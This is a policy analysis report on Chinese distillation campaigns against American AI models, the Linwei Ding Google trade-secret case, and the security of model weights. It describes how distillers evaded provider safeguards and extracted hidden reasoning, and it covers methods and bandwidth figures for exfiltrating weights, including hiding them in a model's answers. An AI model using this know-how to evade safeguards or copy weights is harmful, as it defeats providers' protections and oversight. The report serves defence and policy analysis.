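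The average could well be higher, because requests from coding programs often include long files and a record of earlier steps. At 20,000 tokens per exchange, the share would be about 20%, but Alibaba itself would have sent much of that extra text.

On either assumption, Alibaba still needed a base model from somewhere else. But distillation could still account for more than 2% of what a Qwen model can do, because post-training has a large effect on how well a model reasons and writes code, even though it uses far less text than pre-training. The Shanghai researchers considered 10,750 examples worth training a 72-billion-parameter model on, and Alibaba's campaign produced about 14,000 times as many exchanges. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

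The count is also a poor guide to how many exchanges ended up in a training set. A developer throws some answers away. It may use others only for grading, or to clean up data it already has, as Z.AI did with most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it over ten days in June. Alibaba also had Claude help build its internal software for developing models. This is ordinary programming assistance, though it may have been as valuable to the company as training data.

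### How good the evidence is

All the counts come from the providers, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic attributes each campaign to a company "with high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that saw the same activity. For its February report, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's with the public profiles of senior staff. That is strong evidence if Anthropic describes it accurately. Johnson noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for naming people linked to Moonshot.

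Shared networks make attribution harder. Some accounts in one of the pools that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to separate the traffic of several companies, and its method isn't public. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it has long supported export controls on chips and presents the campaigns as a reason to keep them. On the other hand, a company gains little commercially by admitting that its competitors got past its defences for months.

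Some evidence doesn't depend on the providers. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In one paper, researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit described using GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks. By November, Reuters had gone through more than 300 documents, including company disclosures and job advertisements. The documents show that distillation from American models is common in China and that some of its users have no need to hide it. But most of the documented cases involve small, specialised models, so they don't show how much the leading developers rely on distillation.

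Security researchers outside the companies have confirmed part of OpenAI's account. In early July, they showed that they could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services, which confirms that the weakness existed but not who else exploited it. Tom's Hardware reported that the same attacks no longer worked after the providers acknowledged the researchers' report.

The joint advisory should carry more weight than a company's blog post, since intelligence agencies may have sources that Anthropic lacks. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train "their R1 and V3 models", but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. The claim makes sense only if the agencies also meant the later versions that DeepSeek published under the same names.

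| DeepSeek version | Released | Teachers on the agencies' list that had newly become available |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 previews |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4; barely Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

(The table omits two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI sold no models under those names.) Even on this reading, the dates don't fit. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the period the agencies give ends in mid-2025. The agencies may have combined reports from different periods without adjusting the dates. Such an error doesn't make the accusation false, but the advisory can't show that the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek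 famous, depended on any teacher outside the GPT-4 family. The agencies and Anthropic also differ slightly about Moonshot. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's September report describes campaigns against the Opus models.

The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of the six companies' AI development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic's February figure of 150,000 exchanges is a poor fit with that view for DeepSeek in 2025. At 2,000 tokens each, those exchanges would be 0.3 billion tokens, or 0.002% of the text that V3 needed. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, which hasn't published a count. The 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July 2026 make the agencies' view more plausible for DeepSeek's later models. But scale alone can't show that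 distillation is critical, because a company might collect a great deal of data that improves its model only slightly. A better test is how a developer's progress changes when it can no longer collect this data.

### The Chinese replies

Moonshot has given the most direct response. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that Kimi K3's performance came from original changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot was denying that distillation explains the performance, but its statement could be true even if it had trained the model partly on Claude's answers.

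The Chinese government has denied the charge and defended distillation. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting if a company's conduct did amount to theft, but they made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. In public, Beijing has accused Washington of "hegemonism" in AI and said that American companies do similar things (Reuters). In September it threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to contain Chinese development, according to Tom's Hardware.

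Beijing has a point about American companies. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly training Claude on copied song lyrics, and one claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic says this was fair use (Music Business Worldwide). A company that defends training on other people's text without permission is in an awkward position when it objects to rivals training on its own. But American companies also object to the stolen cards and false identities, which would be fraud however a court rules on training. Their own training practices also have no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

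### What the defences have achieved

The providers try to detect distillers, give them less useful text, and make repeated attempts expensive. They look for patterns across requests, such as tens of thousands of variations on a data analysis request from coordinated accounts, because a single request looks innocent. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a whole network before acting, instead of banning accounts one by one. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about campaigns, although Anthropic believes that antitrust rules make this harder.

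Besides having Claude summarise its reasoning, Anthropic has restricted customers' ability to make changes to a conversation that might expose the full reasoning trace. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the student model learns from worse material. They acknowledge that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A legitimate customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would also get worse answers without knowing why.

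On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company admits it doesn't know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports.

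Anthropic's range is wide. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. The measure also covers only reasoning. Distillers can still train on final answers, or buy records of conversations that ordinary users had through resellers. The provider can't easily tell those conversations from normal use.

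Anthropic's defences against distillation also burden legitimate customers. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, even when Claude produced no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. Clubic reports that several developers had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic has also turned away significant revenue, according to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

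Distillers have reacted by moving to easier targets. Before it released GLM-5.3, Z.AI tried to collect data on cyberattack skills from Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic says Z.AI's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. If one company improves its safeguards, distillers may therefore just switch to another company's models.

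The first reports of an effect on Chinese releases came in late November, in Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026). Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Another person said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become so difficult to distill.

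These reports come from anonymous sources, and only one person made the connection for GLM-5.5. But the sources know the Chinese companies' affairs, and their reports suggest that both companies relied on answers from American models enough that losing them caused problems. That supports the agencies' view more than the raw counts do. It doesn't show that the companies can't develop models without a teacher model, since Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, on 23 November.

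Z.AI had still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, until a new American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. The same person told Reuters that the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. It is now hard to know how long the safeguards alone would have delayed the model.

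## The theft of Google's trade secrets

Distillation gives a developer training data, but not the machines for training or the methods for running them. Employees of American companies know those methods, and a few have left with documents describing them. In the best-documented AI case, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China. A jury convicted him of theft and economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions.

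### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job was to make graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI models, work efficiently there. Google buys its GPUs from another company but also designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern TPUs and include the chip's instruction set, the design of the machines that hold it and the software that manages them. Two cover Google's GPU machines and the software that lets thousands of GPUs communicate and divide up work. The other two cover the SmartNIC, a network card with a Google-designed chip that moves data quickly between machines. Ding took descriptions of the supercomputer on which Google trains its models, but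 none of the seven categories includes a model's weights, training data or design.

Accounts of how much he took differ because they count different things. The indictment cites more than 1,000 confidential files, while the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cites more than 2,000 pages. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the government claimed at trial that 105 of the documents were trade secrets, so most of the files were probably confidential but not trade secrets.

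### How the files left Google

Ding's job gave him access to the files. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied their contents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google logged transfers out of its network, but prosecutors say this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that had offered to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips, work close to what he did at Google. He did not tell Google about either company. That November he presented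 Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A few days later he circulated a company document that claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he copied more files to a second personal account from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

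On about 29 December, Google learned of Ding's presentation in Beijing and cut off his network access. It then searched his network history and found the year of uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

Google's logs had therefore held the evidence for up to 19 months. The company also had a system meant to raise an alert when an employee's badge and login were used in different places, but prosecutors mention no such alert in Ding's case. Tighter limits on who can read a file wouldn't have stopped him, since he needed many of these files for his work. Checking large transfers to personal accounts might have, though no system of this kind can stop an employee from remembering what he has read.

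### The trial and the sentence

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets because Google hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep them secret, as the law requires. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled its confidential material incoherently. They also told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Prosecutors replied that the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. The jury took three hours to find him guilty of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, Bloomberg Government reported.

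To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June 2026, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

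Prosecutors still asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while the defence wanted three months of home confinement. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what Ding had done (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

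In October both sides were appealing, Ding against his conviction and the Justice Department against the acquittal.

### Whether the Chinese government was behind it

After the verdict, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The evidence for this came from late 2023. In a November presentation to investors, Ding cited national policies that promote AI. In December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the schemes through which China pays people working abroad to bring their knowledge home, and wrote that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. The Justice Department says the trial evidence also showed that he meant to help two state-controlled entities develop a supercomputer and custom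 chips.

But the espionage counts covered thefts between June 2022 and April 2023. Chhabria said at a hearing that he found it "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did that autumn, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding planned to give trade secrets to anyone in it. At most, he concluded, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the end of 2023.

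Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the espionage law does not require prosecutors to show that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News. The case therefore does not support the claim that the Chinese state directed Ding, though the acquittal doesn't prove that no official knew about him. An appeals court may yet restore the convictions, but they would establish only what Ding intended, not whether anyone in Beijing had asked him for anything.

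China may still encourage theft without ordering it. A founder who wants state customers or funding from talent programmes has a reason to promise the best foreign technology, as Ding did. But he applied to the Shanghai programme months after taking the files he was charged with stealing, so his application is better evidence of how he hoped to profit from them than of why he took them.

### What the know-how is worth

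No public evidence shows that Ding's files improved a Chinese model. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone had used the files, so the trial left their value largely untested. The claim about skipping the design process came from prosecutors, who were trying to win a conviction, and Ding was making a sales pitch when he claimed to be one of ten people in the world who could copy Google's system.

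Such files could still help a developer that is short of chips. Training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. A chip waiting for data from another is idle, and if one fails, the whole run may have to restart from the last saved copy. Better networking and management software reduce this lost time.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a theoretical maximum of 1,000 trillion operations a second. If poor software keeps them at 25% of that maximum on average, a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 28 days. At 40%, it takes about 17 days. To get the same improvement from hardware, the developer would need another 6,000 chips. American export controls can stop it from buying those chips, but not from running better software on the ones it has. This software know-how may matter even more to a developer with slower chips,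 because it has to connect more of them to do the same work.

The GPU and networking files are probably the most useful for this purpose, because Chinese developers already have GPUs. The TPU files would mainly help a company that designs its own chips, which would still need a factory able to make them. Most of the software files were design documents, which engineers would have to turn into working code and adapt to different machines. Ding had also spent years working on Google's GPU software, so he could have taken much of what he knew to China without copying any files.

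Know-how takes longer to put to use than a stolen model, which soon becomes outdated, but a developer can apply it to its next model and the one after that. The instruction set of a particular TPU matters little once Google has replaced the chip, but a good way of keeping thousands of chips busy may remain useful through several generations of hardware, though it stops being an advantage once competitors work it out for themselves. Ding's newest files from the main period of theft were more than three years old when the judge sentenced him, so the chip details have presumably lost much of their value.

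### Sanctions on the investors

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on MiraclePlus, the start-up incubator that had hosted Ding's presentation in Beijing, along with three of its affiliates. It acted under a January 2023 law that covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

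MiraclePlus matters more than Zhisuan because it has backed some of China's most promising start-ups. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, runs it as the successor to the Chinese branch of the American incubator Y Combinator. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denies having invested and wants the sanctions lifted. According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. This is a guess, but the indictment and the denial could both be true if Google discovered the theft before any money changed hands.

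China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The sanctions give other Chinese investors a reason to ask founders where their technology came from, which a one-year sentence for an engineer in California probably doesn't. But the sanctions came almost three years after Ding's presentation. If Zhisuan had been a working company with Google's designs, it could have been using them all that time.

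### Other cases and the cost of suspicion

Two other engineers with links to China received even shorter sentences. Zhang Xiaolang, who stole self-driving technology from Apple, got 120 days in 2024, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024). Police arrested him in 2018 before he could board a plane to China. Peter Kisang Kim, formerly of the chip company Broadcom, got eight months. The Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison For Theft* says that he consulted the stolen secrets while working for a Chinese start-up, though it doesn't describe his as an AI case. Nobody has shown that Ding used Google's secrets in this way.

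Cases like these can make life harder for Chinese-born engineers who have done nothing wrong. Chhabria himself said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the Ding case over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. (He later rejected Ding's claim that they had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.)

American AI laboratories employ many researchers born in China. If some leave because their employers or the government treat them as potential spies, they can legally take years of experience to Chinese developers. It is hard to say how many would leave for this reason, but a few experienced engineers could easily be more useful to a Chinese laboratory than Ding's 105 documents.

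The usual reply is that security needn't depend on where anyone was born. Google could have caught Ding earlier by examining large uploads to personal accounts, and it could check every employee's uploads this way. It also limits network access for staff who travel to China, a rule based on destination, although it presumably affects people with family there most. Prosecutors also pursue thefts unconnected to China. Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving secrets from Google and later worked for Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

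This is a good answer about company security, but it is less convincing as a defence of the prosecution. The evidence couldn't support the espionage counts, which had turned a theft by one engineer into a case about the Chinese state. The theft counts alone carried up to ten years in prison each.

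## Whether model weights can be stolen

The trade secrets in the Ding case did not include any model's weights. A thief who copied the weights of a closed frontier model would have the finished product and would not need to build anything from design documents. No public evidence shows that anyone in China has done this.

### The public record

Alper reported for Reuters in the autumn of 2026, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases are known of malicious actors stealing a model's weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted one certain and one arguable case in which a model among the best of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's first Llama, in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. In both cases the files apparently came from someone who had received them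 legitimately, and nothing ties either leak to China. But Chinese researchers could download the leaked files like anyone else. If the ChatBIT team did start from the first Llama, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, it may have got the weights from the leak.

Thieves have taken less prominent models since then. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covers the second quarter of the year. In that period, extortion groups stole proprietary models, source code and prompts from organisations in North America and Europe and threatened to publish them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). One victim, a healthcare organisation, lost its own AI models and pharmaceutical research, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026).

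The same Google report names a Chinese state espionage group, UNC6508, that targets AI research at universities and medical and military research institutions in North America. Infosecurity Magazine says the wider targeting "went beyond AI labs and frontier AI companies", which implies that those companies were targets too, but it names no frontier developer that lost a model. In February 2026 Google had written that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threats (skilled, patient hacking groups, most of them backed by states). It had seen frequent attempts to extract models' abilities through queries.

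The security company CrowdStrike attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies to groups linked to China, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). This is a vendor's count and includes intrusions for any purpose, so it is weak evidence about the theft of model weights.

It is unclear how much the lack of a known theft proves. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. Some of UNC6508's intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. A company that discovers a theft may also keep quiet about it.

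The distillation campaigns are some evidence against a secret theft. Alibaba and Moonshot would have had little reason to collect millions of Claude's answers through false accounts in the summer of 2026 if they had already had Claude's weights. The campaigns are not evidence against theft by Chinese intelligence agencies, which might use a stolen model themselves without sharing it with any company.

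In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, asking among other things whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The senators also asked how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights, and requested answers by 20 May, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

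Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, sent letters dated 30 September to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them to describe their defences and provide data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. Alper reported that neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy had immediately commented. No company appears to have published its answers to either set of letters, so the public still depends on what the companies choose to disclose.

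### RAND's security levels

Most discussions of how well a company protects its weights use a scale from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the most capable attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
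| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

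By RAND's definition, states run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 security is meant to stop, but only a handful that would require SL5. A Chinese attempt to steal the weights of the best American model could plausibly be among that handful.

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code or misusing someone's credentials. Another covers attacks specific to AI, among which RAND counts distillation. The remaining four are eavesdropping and other unusual access to networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers' products, and human intelligence, which means bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. Strength in one area also doesn't make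 up for a gap in another. For example, good encryption is of little help against an employee who has permission to read the weights and takes a bribe.

RAND based the scale on the judgement of 32 experts it interviewed, 14 of them senior or security staff at frontier AI companies, and its feasibility scores are a rough average of their opinions. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, SL5 may be unattainable. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible.

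Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a more detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. It is written for AI data centres and is meant to preserve as much productivity as possible. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 that covers hardware, software, staff and buildings.

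### What the laboratories say about their own security

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that weight security is a common element of the safety policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. These policies describe what the companies intend to do, but outsiders have little way of checking whether they have done it.

Anthropic has been fairly explicit about the limits of its security. In 2025 it said it had implemented its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is supposed to protect well against most attackers who try to steal weights. AI Lab Watch, a site critical of the companies' safety planning, notes that the standard does not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It therefore does not cover a determined Chinese intelligence operation.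 The standard is roughly equivalent to SL3 in RAND's terms.

Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's security levels. It recommends about SL4 once AI research and development is largely automated, and about SL3 for models slightly below that capability. AI Lab Watch objects that these are only recommendations and that the policy lacks the details that would make its plans credible.

Outside estimates are similar or lower. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at about SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, since the companies don't publish their level. Attack Surface AI also notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023.

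If these estimates are about right, the leading companies can stop most criminals and probably many dishonest employees from stealing model weights. Outsiders have no good grounds for saying that the companies could stop a state that made stealing them a top priority.

IFP warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Because the levels on the scale depend on what attackers can do, a company that keeps the same defences could drop to a lower level.

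### How long it takes to copy a model

The size of a frontier model gives defenders one advantage. The time needed to copy it over a network is

time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bits per second

A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes, or 2.4 × 10¹³ bits at 8 bits per byte.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 3 terabytes |
|---|---|
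| 1 gigabit per second | 6.7 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.8 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 28 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 278 days |

A good home connection can carry a gigabit per second, and data centres have far more. Without a limit on transfer speed, a thief could copy the model overnight, before anyone had looked at the logs. A limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch the copying to four weeks, giving defenders that long to notice.

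A four-week transfer gives defenders time to stop a theft only if someone is monitoring for it. The evidence of Ding's uploads went unnoticed in Google's logs for up to 19 months, long enough for a thief to copy the model about twenty times at 10 megabits per second. For this reason, some researchers want a fixed cap on the data that can leave a data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example of a 10-gigabyte cap, under which nobody could steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even when an attempt goes undetected. An intruder who has taken control of the software might switch off a software limit.

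A cap on data leaving the data centre has to leave room for customers' answers. If a service generates a million tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, its answers take up 32 megabits per second, and a cap set there would let out 3 terabytes of weights in less than nine days. Text compresses much better than weights do, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers and lowering the cap accordingly. With tenfold compression, which is only an assumption here, the service would need 3.2 megabits per second, and the theft would take 87 days.

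Chinese developers trail by about six months. With a cap of 1.5 megabits per second, stealing the weights would take that long, and by then they would probably have a model of similar quality anyway. But the service in this example needs twice that bandwidth, even after compression. The provider could spread the service over several data centres to reduce the traffic from each, but it would then have more copies of the weights to guard.

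A stricter design in the same paper gives customers no direct access to the best model. A weaker model writes the answers and sends short queries to the best one, which returns very few bits. This protects the best model's weights well, but customers presumably get worse answers than they would from using it directly.

A thief might also try to hide pieces of the weights inside the model's ordinary answers. A cap on total traffic would slow this theft but not reveal it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model could plausibly have produced the answers that leave the server, with the aim of making covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

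These limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. Three terabytes fit on one portable drive, which is why RAND's SL4 bans devices near the machines that store the weights. RAND's experts also disagreed about whether output limits work. Some called them extremely useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

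They were probably thinking of different situations. An unreleased model has no outside customers, so its developer can set a very low cap with little downside. It is also the model most worth stealing, since a thief can't buy its answers. The case for caps is therefore much stronger before release than after.

### What the thief gains and lacks

According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power to use it. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

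Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything that a holder of open weights can, including removing the model's refusals and distilling it into another model using its full output probabilities and reasoning. A Chinese developer could use distillation to improve its own model and never release the stolen one, which would make the theft hard to prove.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's first report, notes that the weights also reveal some of the methods used to make them. But the thief still lacks the other ingredients needed to develop such models, and has to steal again or catch up by other means when the American company releases a better one.

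Running a 3-trillion-parameter model takes at least 38 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A Chinese intelligence agency could surely find that many, and it might need only a few such sets to use the model for a task like planning cyberattacks. A company that offered the stolen model to the public would need far more chips, which it could otherwise use for its own models.

Hackers could try to use other people's chips. UNC6508 appears to have run an open-weight model on its victims' cloud computers, according to eSecurity Planet. This might work for a small model, but the owner of 38 expensive chips would probably notice if a stranger was constantly using them.

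A stolen model also loses value quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a rival could train an equally good model two years after the theft with an eighth of the original compute. The value would fall even sooner if the thief could download an equally good model for free, and the best open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by only about six months.

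### Whether a theft would erase the American lead

Khanna warns in letters that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click if it stole the weights of an advanced model. This is right in a narrow sense, because a stolen copy of the best model would close the gap as quickly as an open release would, and chip controls and account bans could not undo that.

The main reply is that after a theft the American companies would still have more chips and the ability to build a successor, so their next release would put them ahead again. A single theft would thus gain China about six months, and it would have to keep stealing models to stay level. This reply is fairly convincing as long as people do most of the work of building models.

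It becomes weaker if a stolen model can do much of that work itself. The thief would then have something close to a research staff, limited mainly by the chips available to run it. This is presumably why Google DeepMind ties its SL4 recommendation to the automation of AI research. Thefts that would have mattered little in 2024 could therefore matter a great deal later.

Khanna also wrote that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity if it stole such a model. Better models from American companies wouldn't reduce that danger, so the case for security doesn't depend entirely on competition with China.

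### What stronger security costs

Security measures that slow American research also shorten the lead over China, but more gradually than a theft would. Suppose a theft would shorten the lead by six months, and the chance of one is 20% a year. The expected loss is then 1.2 months a year. Measures that slowed an American company's progress by 10% would also lose 1.2 months a year, so they would only break even, assuming they prevented every theft and Chinese progress stayed the same. The six months and the 20% are invented, and people who disagree about security often seem to disagree about these two figures. Someone who thinks theft is nearly certain should accept a large slowdown, whereas someone who thinks Chinese labs would gain little from the weights should accept almost none.

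RAND's experts agreed on the cheaper measures, SL1 and SL2, which are mostly good practice for any technology company. They also agreed that confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted or otherwise shielded while a chip uses them, would be a major improvement, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

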